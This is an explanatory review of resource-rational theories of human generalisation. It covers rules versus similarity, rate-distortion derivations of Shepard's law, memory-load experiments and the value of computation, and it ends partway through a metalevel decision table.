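# Resource-Rational Accounts of Human Generalisation

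## What generalisation is and what it means to think with limited resources

Generalisation means applying what one has learned from past cases to a new one. When a restaurant adds a dish to its menu, a regular customer who has never tasted it remembers how she liked other things made with the same spices, and within a minute she has a fair idea whether to order it. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2025), a review of how psychologists have explained generalisation, uses this kind of prediction as an example, along with deciding whether a hotdog is a sandwich.

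The customer has little information and little time to think. Resource-rational accounts of the mind connect these two facts. On these accounts, people use their limited time, memory and energy about as well as a limited mind can, and the limits help to determine what carries over from old cases to new ones. One question is whether these limits shape how people generalise or only make them slower and less accurate. Another is whether analogy to solved problems explains how people choose what to compute. The customer could go through the ingredients, recall the last curry she ate, ask the friend across the table, or give up and order the usual. Perhaps she chooses among these by repeating the thinking that worked for a similar decision in the past.

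### Rules, similarity and abstract patterns

Thalmann and Schulz (2025) sort human generalisation into three mechanisms: simple rules, similarity to known cases, and abstract rules. A simple rule sets the boundary of a category, which for sandwiches might be "food flattened between two pieces of bread". Someone who holds that rule can classify a grilled cheese sandwich on first sight but has trouble with an open-faced one. Wu and colleagues add that good rules are hard to find because rules combine freely, which gives a learner infinitely many candidates to search.

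A person who generalises by similarity compares a new case with remembered ones and expects similar cases to have similar results. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard formalised this idea by placing stimuli in a "psychological space", where two stimuli are close together if people often confuse them. He argued that the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them. He reasoned that a category occupies a region of unknown extent in this space, so a stimulus farther from a known member is less likely to belong to the category. Similarity is easy to compute, but as the philosopher Nelson Goodman complained, any two things are alike in endless respects, so a theory of similarity needs to specify which respects count.

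An abstract rule describes a pattern without specifying the items in it. Thalmann and Schulz cite an experiment in which seven-month-old infants recognised an ABA pattern of syllables even when every syllable was new. In another, adults learned to sort sets of three bars by whether the bars rose steadily in length, and then applied the same rule to the brightness of circles.

People use more than one mechanism to generalise. In category-learning experiments, they tend to start with a simple rule, then shift towards comparing items with stored examples as the same examples repeat. Theorists have also moved towards models that combine rules and similarity. Wu and colleagues treat Bayesian concept learning as an influential hybrid of this kind. In this model, the learner considers many possible boundaries at once and weights each by its probability, with narrow boundaries getting more weight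 when they fit the examples. Each boundary is a rule, but averaging over them gives graded judgements that resemble those based on similarity.

Human generalisation also fails in regular ways, and one of these failures bears directly on limited resources. In a 2014 experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, Vermaercke and colleagues trained people and rats to sort items into two categories. In one version of the task, a simple rule separated the categories. The other version required weighing two dimensions together. With enough training, both species learned both versions equally well. When tested on new items, the rats did about as well as before on both versions. People also did about as well as before on the version with a simple rule, but they did substantially worse on the other.

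Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people rely too heavily on rules. Limited capacity is probably not enough to explain this. Although a rule takes little room in memory, rats presumably have less capacity than people, and they did not show the same fault. If saving resources explains the habit, the reason must be that simple rules work in most situations people meet, so someone who tries them first does well overall but badly in a task designed so that they fail. The experiment does not test this idea, and testing it would first require a definition of doing well with limited resources.

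### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

Mid-twentieth-century economists worked with an ideal chooser, "economic man", who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can compute which option is best. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that such an ideal would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

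Herbert Simon, an economist who later helped to found artificial intelligence, proposed replacing economic man with a chooser whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (McSweeney, 2010) recounts that Simon set out the idea in a 1953 RAND Corporation study, published a polished version in 1955 and first used the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. In one of his examples, a man selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time, he can take the first that reaches that price, without ranking every price he might get. Simon called stopping at the first good-enough option "satisficing". He also observed that part of a chooser's environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", because a limit on computation restricts what an animal can do just as its top running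 speed does.

The psychologist John R. Anderson concentrated on the environment. In rational analysis, the method he introduced in 1990, a researcher specifies the goal of a mental ability, models the environment in which it operates, and derives the behaviour that would best serve the goal there, assuming as little as possible about computational limits. Anderson (2025) uses memory as an example in *Rational Analysis*. Readers of a *New York Times* headline must recall what its words refer to, and the pattern in which words recur in headlines predicts, at least qualitatively, how human memory behaves. The headline data are a partial answer to critics who have called many such models "just-so" stories, in which the theorist makes up an environment to fit the data. Anderson grants that the method has mostly dealt with single steps, such as retrieving one memory, which limits its use for long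 chains of thought.

Computer scientists came at the problem from the side of the machine. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave a formal definition of bounded optimality. A chess program that always finds the right move is no use if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long, so they looked for the best program instead of the best move:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

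$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it may face, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in those environments. Some program always meets this standard, because each program is compared only with others for the same machine. Which program is best can depend on the time limit. Suppose a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. If the deadline is eight seconds, it runs only the seven-second procedure.

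Russell and Subramanian also described the difficulty of working out the ideal sequence of computations afresh for each decision. This is often harder than the decision itself, and it uses up time as well. Metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop, is therefore worth doing only if it takes little time and computation. Analogy is appealing largely because noticing that a problem resembles a solved one might be a quick way to decide how to think about it.

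Psychologists then put a brain in the machine's place. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, set out the method they call resource-rational analysis, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, expressed its central idea as a formula for the best strategy, $h^{*}$:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] \Big)$$

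- $h$ is a strategy, that is, a procedure made up of a series of computations, and $H_B$ is the set of strategies that the brain $B$ can run. (Lieder and Griffiths say "heuristic" for strategy.)
- $s_0$ is the starting point: what the person observes and what she already believes.
- $E$ is the environment, which affects how likely each result is.
- $u(\text{result})$ is how good the resulting decision, judgement or change of belief is for her.
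- $t_h$ is the time the strategy takes, $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources it uses or ties up meanwhile, and $\lambda$ is what a unit of those resources would be worth, per unit of time, if she spent it on something else.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by probability, and $\arg\max$ picks the strategy for which the difference in the large brackets is greatest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the restaurant customer has three strategies. Following a rule such as "order something spicy" takes one minute and leads on average to a meal worth 6 points. Recalling similar dishes takes five minutes and leads to 7.5 points. Thinking through every ingredient of every dish takes twenty minutes and leads to 8. If a minute of her attention is worth 0.1 points, the strategies score 5.9, 7.0 and 6.0 after subtracting the value of her time, so she should generalise by similarity.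 If she is in a hurry and a minute is worth 0.5 points, they score 5.5, 5.0 and −2, so she should use the rule, even though the meals are worth the same as before.

Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, development and learning have already found serviceable strategies for most decisions, so people don't have to calculate the best one each time. They expect these strategies to be imperfect, because the processes that produced them are limited too. They present resource rationality as a way of deriving models of the mind, not as a new standard for grading people's judgements. In practice, a researcher formalises a problem, posits some elementary mental operations and the resources each uses, derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against resource use, and compares it with what people do. The same trade-off applies to a single further step of thinking, whose net benefit is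 called the value of computation. Some critics doubt that a theory with so many adjustable assumptions can be falsified, but the framework has kept growing, and *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book-length account of it.

The formula does not fully explain how people choose a strategy in a new situation. Keeping a separate strategy for every situation would take too many mental resources, and Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that choosing among many strategies is itself hard. They suggest that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and in 2020 they thought research had only begun to identify them.

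### Human limits and human intelligence

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues more broadly that much of what seems characteristic of human intelligence comes from limits on time, computation and communication.

The first limited resource is time. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience and has to learn some things, such as what a tiger looks like, from very few examples. People therefore need strong inductive biases, which are anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Engineers can often collect more data instead. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on over 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to produce that much.

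He thinks people break problems into parts and reuse partial solutions because their computation is limited. His example is the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in 20 moves or fewer by consulting a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their whole method fits in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side.

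A simulation by Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, supports the point about subgoals. Agents managed a farm but could plan only one step ahead, and one variable, crowding, grew exponentially unless they controlled it. Agents that pursued the final goal directly scored 0.069, while agents that first pursued a subgoal, which included bringing crowding to zero, scored 0.696. Both groups had the same planning capacity, but the subgoal made the problem simple enough for one-step planning.

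Communication is limited because one brain cannot copy its contents into another. Griffiths traces language, teaching and the institutions that pass knowledge between generations to this limit. The limits on time, computation and communication also make each other worse. A short life gives a slow brain less time to work, and poor communication makes it harder to use what other people have worked out.

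Limited resources explain the contrast between people and machines better than the contrast between people and other animals. Griffiths grants that all vertebrates share these limits, and the rats in Vermaercke's experiment had them but did not favour rules as people do. The limits alone therefore do not produce the human way of generalising, so the explanation has to come from the strategies people use. Griffiths suggests that people manage such a wide range of tasks partly because they reuse knowledge and subroutines acquired in other tasks, and he treats the choice of which learned computation to run as a problem of metareasoning. This is close to the proposal about analogy, but it does not explain how a person recognises that an old computation fits a new task.

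### Markov decision processes

To study such choices precisely, many researchers describe problems in a common form, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent's environment similarly, except that in their version each action leads to a single state with certainty.

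A commuter's morning makes a small MDP with three states: home, station and office. The rewards are minutes lost, so they are negative.

| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Walk to the office | She reaches the office | −25 |
| Home | Walk to the station | She reaches the station | −5 |
| Station | Try for a train | 0.8 chance: she reaches the office. 0.2 chance: no train runs and she is still at the station | −10 |

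The office ends the process and has value 0. The value of any other state is the best total reward the commuter can expect from there on:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$. At the station this gives $V = -10 + 0.2V$, so $V = -12.5$. From home, going by the station is worth $-5 - 12.5 = -17.5$, which is better than the −25 for walking all the way. If the chance of no train rises to 0.6, the value of the station falls to −25 and the value of the route through it falls to −30, so she should walk. A policy specifies an action for each state, and planning means looking for the policy with the highest value. In a new city the commuter knows none of these numbers, so she has to generalise from places she has lived before.

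A Markov decision process (MDP) with three states can be solved by hand in a minute. Chess has far too many states to list, and each further step of looking ahead multiplies the possibilities, so a planner with limited resources has to drop details, look less far ahead or reuse earlier results. Researchers can also describe thinking itself as an MDP. Each state is what the person currently believes, and the actions are the computations she could run next, plus the option of stopping to act. Each computation carries a negative reward for the time and effort it takes.

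## How limits on memory shape what people generalise

A learner who cannot remember everything separately has to store some different things as one. She then applies whatever she learns about one of them to the others. If the restaurant customer remembers dishes only as "spicy" or "mild", one bad spicy dish will put her off all the spicy dishes, including those she has never tried. A limit on memory can therefore produce generalisation by itself, though how good the generalisation is depends on which things she merges.

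### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon, deals with this choice. The rate of a representation is the average number of bits it keeps about the thing it stands for, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Its distortion is the average cost of the errors that result from what it drops. A learner with a capacity of $C$ bits should use the representation that solves

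$$\min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)} \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, \hat{x})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(x; \hat{x}) \le C$$

The learner represents a stimulus $x$ as $\hat{x}$ with probability $p(\hat{x} \mid x)$. The loss $L(x, \hat{x})$ measures how bad it is to take $x$ for $\hat{x}$, and its average is the distortion. The rate is the mutual information $I(x; \hat{x})$, the number of bits by which knowing either $x$ or $\hat{x}$ reduces uncertainty about the other.

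Suppose there are four equally likely stimuli with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The learner encodes them one at a time and later has to reproduce the value. The penalty for an error is the square of its size.

| Bits | Best grouping | Responses | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1.5, 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2.5 | 1.25 |

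With one bit she can have two groups, and splitting them down the middle is best. If she kept 1 apart and merged the other three, the error would be 0.5. (Encoding long runs of stimuli together would allow a smaller error for the same number of bits per stimulus, and the formula describes that ideal.)

She then meets a new stimulus with the value 1.4. It is closer to 1.5 than to 3.5, so she gives it the response she learned for {1, 2}. If she later discovers that 2 makes her ill, she will avoid 1 and 1.4 too, because her memory does not distinguish them from 2. She will also treat 2.4 and 2.6 as quite different, although they are close together, because they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between her groups.

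Instead of a fixed capacity, a learner may face a price for each bit. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, put the trade-off in that form:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda I$$

$U$ is the usefulness of what the learner does, $I$ is again the rate, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. With the four stimuli, and usefulness equal to minus the squared error, the learner does best to keep two bits if $\lambda$ is less than 0.25, one bit if it is between 0.25 and 1, and none if it is more than 1. This trade-off has the same structure as Lieder and Griffiths's formula for the best strategy, with information as the only resource. Arumugam and colleagues apply the trade-off to the question of what a learner should try to find out in an unfamiliar environment. A learner with little time may do better to aim for a good-enough action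 that takes few bits to identify than to explore as though she could find the best one.

The cost function also answers Goodman's objection that similarity is empty until we specify the respects in which things are alike. The relevant respects are those in which the function penalises mistakes heavily. If odd-numbered stimuli were safe to eat and even-numbered ones poisonous, a learner with one bit of memory should group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, even though 1 is nearer to 2 than to 3. She would then have no obvious way to treat 1.4. A memory limit makes her generalise, but how well she does on new cases depends on whether the cost function she learned under still applies to them.

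### Deriving Shepard's law from limited capacity

In Shepard's universal law, generalisation falls as $e^{-kd}$, where $d$ is distance in psychological space and $k$ is a positive constant. Researchers have found roughly this pattern across many senses and several species. In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, Sims (2018) derives the law from limited capacity.

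He treats perception as a channel that cannot transmit every detail and that keeps the average cost of error as low as it can. A standard result in rate-distortion theory gives the form of the best such channel:

$$p(\hat{x} \mid x) = \frac{p(\hat{x})\, e^{s L(x, \hat{x})}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $p(\hat{x})$ is how often the learner perceives $\hat{x}$ overall, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $s$ is negative and depends on capacity. Because of the exponential, a good channel still makes mistakes but rarely makes serious ones.

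Shepard measured generalisation, $G$, by comparing how often people confuse two stimuli, in either direction, with how often they identify each one correctly:

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\; p(x \mid \hat{x})}{p(x \mid x)\; p(\hat{x} \mid \hat{x})}}$$

When one puts the best channel into this measure, the overall frequencies and the $Z$ terms cancel. If correct perception costs nothing and a confusion costs the same in both directions, all that remains is

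$$G = e^{s L(x, \hat{x})}$$

Generalisation therefore falls exponentially with the loss from confusing the two stimuli. If that loss equals their psychological distance, this gives Shepard's law. If it grew with the square of distance, generalisation would follow a bell curve instead, so Sims's result needs an assumption about how loss depends on distance before it can predict how generalisation changes with distance.

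Sims fitted the model to nine published experiments in which people had to identify tastes, colours, line lengths, consonants, musical timbres and other stimuli. The exponential curve matched the data almost exactly. This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because he inferred the costs from the same confusions that he then compared with the curve. He puts more weight on predictions that distinguish his account from Shepard's.

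Rate-distortion theory predicts that a listener who receives less information should generalise more broadly, because the steepness parameter $s$ is the slope of the curve that relates rate to distortion. In an experiment by Miller and Nicely, people identified consonants through six levels of white noise. Sims assumed that noise changed the amount of information but not how serious it was to confuse two consonants, which let him predict the slope at each noise level without fitting it. The observed slopes followed his predictions closely. Because the noise was in the sound, the experiment shows that generalisation depends on how much information gets through, but leaves open whether the listener's own limits matter in the same way.

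Another prediction is that generalisation should be asymmetric when errors in one direction are penalised more than errors in the other. In an experiment by Kornbrot, people identified the loudness of tones for points that they could exchange for money. The loss function Sims inferred from their errors was asymmetric when overestimates lost more points than underestimates, and symmetric when the penalties were equal. Distance in Shepard's space is the same in both directions, so it cannot produce this asymmetry.

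Sims also ran an identification "experiment" on JPEG, the image compression method, by counting how often it replaced one pixel value with another. The frequency of these confusions fell exponentially as JPEG's own measure of error increased. An algorithm with no beliefs about categories can thus show Shepard's pattern simply because it compresses well, though people might show it for some other reason.

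### An explanation without a capacity limit

Shepard's own explanation, which Bayesian theorists later extended, is that people are uncertain how far a category reaches. Suppose the customer enjoys a dish that scores 60 for heat on a 100-point scale. She thinks the range of heat she likes is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40 points wide, and that 60 is equally likely to fall anywhere within it. The chance that a dish at 70 is also in the range is zero if the range is 10 points wide, one-half if it is 20 and three-quarters if it is 40, which averages to 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.17 for a dish at 80 and 0.08 for a dish at 90. The probability falls steeply at first and then levels off, much like an exponential curve.

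The customer generalises because she lacks evidence about the boundary. She would do so even with perfect taste and memory, and even knowing that 70 is hotter than 60. The listener in Sims's model, by contrast, generalises because his limited capacity makes him mistake one stimulus for another.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing one factor at a time. Sims's derivation implies that people with less capacity should generalise more broadly from the same examples. The Bayesian account implies that they should not, as long as they still perceive the examples accurately. Sims's formula has no term for the number of examples, but the Bayesian account implies that people whose capacity stays the same should generalise more narrowly as they see more examples from the same range. Eight enjoyable dishes that all score between 52 and 60 suggest a narrow range more strongly than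 two such dishes do, so the customer should become less willing to try a dish at 70.

Evidence from lopsided penalties is less decisive, because a Bayesian could hold symmetric beliefs and still lean towards the less penalised error when answering. The two explanations can also both be true. Sims presents efficient coding as extending Bayesian models of perception by replacing an unexplained "internal noise" with a limit on information.

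Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, extended the idea from perception to learning from reward. They added a preference for simple internal representations to standard reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its actions to earn more reward. In two experiments on generalisation, models with this preference reached human-level performance, while traditional models did not. But a better-fitting model is only indirect evidence about capacity. Researchers can test the role of capacity more directly by occupying part of people's working memory, the small store that holds what they are currently thinking about, and observing how they generalise.

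### What happens when working memory is busy

Wills, Graham and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization*, used a task that Shanks and Darby had devised. Participants play an allergist who predicts which meals will make a patient, Mr X, ill. Some foods make him ill separately but not together, and others make him ill together but not separately. The rule is that a pair of foods has the opposite effect to the foods on their own. Participants also learn that ice cream and jelly each make him ill when eaten alone, but they never see the two together. Someone who has found the rule will predict that the combination is safe, while someone who goes by surface similarity will predict an allergic reaction, because the meal resembles two meals that caused one.

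In the first experiment, half of 32 students had to remember six spoken digits during every trial. Wills and colleagues scored the students' answers to new meals from −1, for pure surface similarity, to +1, for consistent use of the rule. The average score was 0.65 without the digits and −0.33 with them. Both groups did equally well on meals they had already seen, although the group with digits took longer to learn them. Ten students, seven of them in the group with digits, never reached the required accuracy in training, so the comparison leaves out many of those who found the double task hardest.

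A second experiment, with 148 students, separated the effect of holding digits in mind during training from the effect of doing so during the test. Students who held digits in mind during training averaged −0.22, and those who did not averaged 0.26. Holding digits during the test made no detectable difference. Wills and colleagues suggest that finding the rule takes effort but using it afterwards takes little.

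Wills, Barrasin and McLaren (2011), in *Working Memory Capacity and Generalization in Predictive Learning*, found that people with larger working memories tended to generalise by the rule and people with smaller ones by surface similarity. Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, cite an experiment by Cobos and colleagues in which people under strict time limits relied on surface features. In Maes and colleagues' own study of 60 people, only 13% followed the rule on every critical test item, 7% followed surface features on every one, and the rest mixed the two.

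In these findings, the people with the least memory to spare relied on rules least. This is evidence against the simplest version of the memory argument, because if people adopted rules to save memory, these people should have relied on them most. The likely reason is that a compact description saves memory only once a person has found it, and finding it requires keeping several cases in mind while testing guesses against them. Students busy with digits had too little memory left for the search, so they ended up memorising more. People may also have relied on rules more than rats did in Vermaercke's experiment because they have more working memory, rather than because they need to save it. Trying the allergist task on animals, as Wills and colleagues proposed, would be a way to check this.

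An experiment on artificial grammar points in the other direction. In *Fast but Not Furious*, Radulescu, Kotsolakou and colleagues (2021) argue that when information arrives faster than people can encode it item by item, they switch to encoding categories. The researchers played 56 adults three-syllable strings with a repeated first syllable, such as "ke ke my", either at normal speed or 1.71 times as fast. The faster speed raised the bits per second without changing the strings. Listeners at that speed accepted 90% of new strings that followed the pattern, against 75% at normal speed. They accepted 99% of familiar strings, against 96% at normal speed. Radulescu and colleagues had planned to judge abstraction by whether the gap between familiar and new strings narrowed. It did, but the interaction that tests for this was not statistically significant.

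If the effect is real, the results may differ from those of the allergist task because one pattern is easier to find than the other. Infants notice a repeated syllable, but the opposites rule contradicts what most people expect. Strain on memory could push people towards an abstraction that is easy to see and keep them from finding one that takes more work. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied the difficulty of the rule and the load together.

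Memory load can also interfere while people are generalising. In *Working memory load impairs transfer learning in human adults*, Balter and Raymond (2023) taught 27 adults that a squirrel and an owl both went with a certain tree, and then that the squirrel also went with a second tree. They then tested whether people would choose the second tree for the owl, a pairing the participants had never seen. People got 72% of these questions right with no memory task, but only 57% when they had to remember a sequence of lit windows while answering, which was not reliably better than guessing. On pairs they had learned directly, they scored about 87% with or without the memory task.

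A learner who had merged the squirrel and the owl into one representation during training would not have needed working memory to answer. The drop suggests that many participants had kept the animals separate and worked out the connection when asked. In the allergist task people could make the connections during training, which may be why load at test did no harm there. The study was small, and the evidence that load hurt transfer more than memory for learned pairs was modest. Still, it shows that people can postpone part of generalising until they need it, which a model of compression during learning leaves out.

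### Fast and slow thinking as compression

The minimum description length principle makes the value of a rule precise. It favours the model $M$ of some data $D$ for which this sum is smallest:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed for what the model leaves unexplained. A model that is too simple makes $L(D \mid M)$ large, while one that fits every chance detail in the data makes $L(M)$ large and tends to predict badly, because those details do not recur in new data.

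In the allergist task, for example, training included 18 kinds of meal, so memorising whether each makes Mr X ill takes 18 bits. The meals come from eight pairs of foods. Someone who knows the opposites rule needs one bit for each pair, or 8 bits, plus the bits for the rule itself. The rule therefore shortens the description if the person can state it in fewer than 10 bits. That depends on the concepts they already have, since someone with a concept of "opposite" will need fewer bits than someone who has to build it. Accounts in which people compress sequences into short programs rest on the same principle.

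Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, use it to explain why people seem to have two ways of thinking, one fast and habitual and the other slow and deliberate. Their model has two neural networks. A "default" network learns a simple policy that captures what has usually worked, and a "control" network, which chooses the actual actions, departs from the default when the situation calls for it. Training maximises

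$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda \big[ L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0) \big]$$

$R$ is total reward, $\pi$ is the control policy and $\pi_0$ is the default policy. $L(\pi_0)$ is the length of the default policy's description, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from the default, and $\lambda$ sets how much description length matters. The agent compresses its own solutions to past tasks. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained such an agent on a family of related tasks, such as finding routes to different goals, it learned new tasks from the family faster than an agent without the pressure to compress.

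The division of labour between the control and default networks resembles the human one in several ways. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one place was correct more often. The full agent followed the cue. After the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent place, much as patients with damage to the front of the brain tend to go to familiar places. The default network had learned to ignore the cue because it could predict the right action without it in most cases.

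The model also reproduces the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word spells a different colour. Reading the word is the default, and naming the ink colour requires departing from it. Moskovitz and colleagues trained one version of the agent only on words without colours and colours without words. When first shown the two together, it still named the colour correctly on most trials and did better than a version without compression.

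These simulations match the direction of human results but not their exact size. In a standard test of habitual against goal-directed choice, each network specialised in one kind of choice only under carefully chosen settings. Other settings produced mixtures. Human data on that test are also mixed, so the lack of a clean division may support the model, but it also makes the model harder to refute. For the argument about memory, the model offers a reason to keep two policies. A compressed policy transfers easily to new tasks, and a less compressed one can correct it when a new task is an exception.

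### When compression makes people inflexible

The correction weakens with practice. Animals trained briefly to press a lever for food soon press less once the food comes whether or not they press, but animals trained for longer keep pressing. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent shows the same persistence. With enough training, the default network absorbs the rewarded action, and the control network is then penalised for doing anything else. The agent adapted more easily when the researchers removed the default network's influence.

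Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, tested people and artificial neural networks on an extra-dimensional shift, a task in which the feature that used to determine the right answer stops mattering and a feature they had learned to ignore determines it instead. For example, someone might learn to sort cards by colour and then have to sort them by shape. Both the people and the networks were less flexible after longer initial training.

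The networks that compressed more strongly also reorganised more when the task changed. The learner with one bit of memory would face the same difficulty. She merged 1 with 2 because they were close in value, so she would have to learn to tell them apart again if it began to matter whether a number was odd or even. She has no stored record of the difference to go back to, whereas people who leave a detail out of a plan can look at the situation again and put it back.

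The evidence in people is less direct because Whitefield and Summerfield used the length of training to vary compression. Longer training could also make people less flexible by strengthening a habit or by making them more confident that the old feature was the right one.

Whitefield and Summerfield also had the networks reconstruct their input, which forced the networks to keep information that the sorting task did not require. These networks kept richer representations and lost less flexibility. A learner who expects the task to change therefore has a reason to store more than she currently needs. The rate-distortion formula can account for this if it averages error over the tasks she may face later, but she would need some idea of which tasks are likely.

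## How to decide whether a further computation is worth its cost

A learner who remembers a detail still has to decide whether to spend time thinking about it. The restaurant customer may remember every curry she has eaten, but going through them all while the waiter stands at the table may take more time than a better dinner is worth. She needs some way to judge beforehand how much the thinking is likely to help.

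Decision analysts put a price on information by asking how much better a decision would turn out with it than without it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit Matheson with extending this method to computation in 1968, the year in which the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of metareasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from carrying it out and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the thinking:

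$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(b_{\text{end}}) - \text{total cost} \mid c \text{ first, then the best continuation}\,\big] - U(b)$$

Here $c$ is the computation, $b$ is what the customer believes now, and $b_{\text{end}}$ is what she believes when she stops. $U(b)$ is the expected worth of the option that looks best to her given $b$. If no available computation has a positive value, she should stop and act.

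### Whether the result could change the choice

Suppose the customer's usual dish, A, is worth 10 points to her. A new dish, B, contains a spice she can't quite identify. B is worth 14 points if the spice is one she loves and 4 if it is one she dislikes. She thinks the two are equally likely, so B is worth 9 on average. Without further thought, she would order A and get 10.

If she works out which spice it is, she will order B half the time and get 14, and order A the other half and get 10. Her expected result rises from 10 to 12, so the thinking is worthwhile if the effort subtracts less than 2 points. If B were worth either 0 or 8, she would order A whatever she found out, so even a quick check would be a waste, although she would still be very uncertain about B.

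The value of checking one option also depends on the other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a safer one is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds for each. Checking either reduces the payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is very low, say −2, the chooser should check the risky option first, because she will take the safer one unless the risky one beats it. If the known value is 1, she should check the safer option first, because she can take the known option if the safer one turns out to be worth only 0.25. A person therefore can't give each kind of computation a fixed priority and use the same ranking for new problems.

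Imagining an option also differs from trying it. A diner who tastes dishes to find a favourite has to eat the bad ones, so she has a reason to avoid dishes that look unpromising. Imagining a bad dish takes no more effort than imagining a good one. Hay and colleagues use this difference to criticise a popular method for choosing which moves a Go program should simulate. The method comes from the theory of slot machines, where each play costs money, so it simulates weak-looking moves too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move.

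### Why looking one step ahead can fail

In the spice example, one check is enough to decide the order. Suppose instead that B is worth 6 points plus two unknown amounts, one for the sauce and one for the side dish, each equally likely to be +3 or −3. If the customer checks the sauce and finds +3, B is worth 9 on average. If she finds −3, it is worth 3 on average. Both are below A's 10, so checking only the sauce never changes her order, and neither does checking only the side dish. If she judges each computation as though it were her last, she will order A without checking either.

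She can do better by checking the sauce first, then checking the side dish only if the sauce is +3. A quarter of the time both are +3, which makes B worth 12, or 2 more than A, so the plan gains 0.5 points on average before the cost of checking. She makes 1.5 checks on average, because she makes the second only half the time, so the plan is worthwhile when each check costs less than 1/3 of a point. Always checking both would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than 1/4 of a point.

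*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, where an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may be too noisy to show that a city is safe, though two or more could, so a manager who looked only one step ahead might never run any. This one-step rule is exact when each further computation helps less than the one before it. Hay and colleagues prove that the rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends a computation, the best policy also keeps computing.

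The rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption behind it does not hold in general, but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

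### Thinking as a Markov decision process

Finding the best plan requires treating thinking as a series of decisions in which each result affects what to think about next. A metalevel Markov decision process (MDP) models thinking this way. Its states are beliefs, and its actions are to perform a computation or to stop. Its transition probabilities give the chance that each computation leads to each new belief, and the reward for stopping with belief $b$ is $U(b)$.

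With the sauce and the side dish, and a cost of 0.2 per check, the values are:

| What she knows | Value of stopping | Value of making the next check | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 10.2 | Check the sauce |
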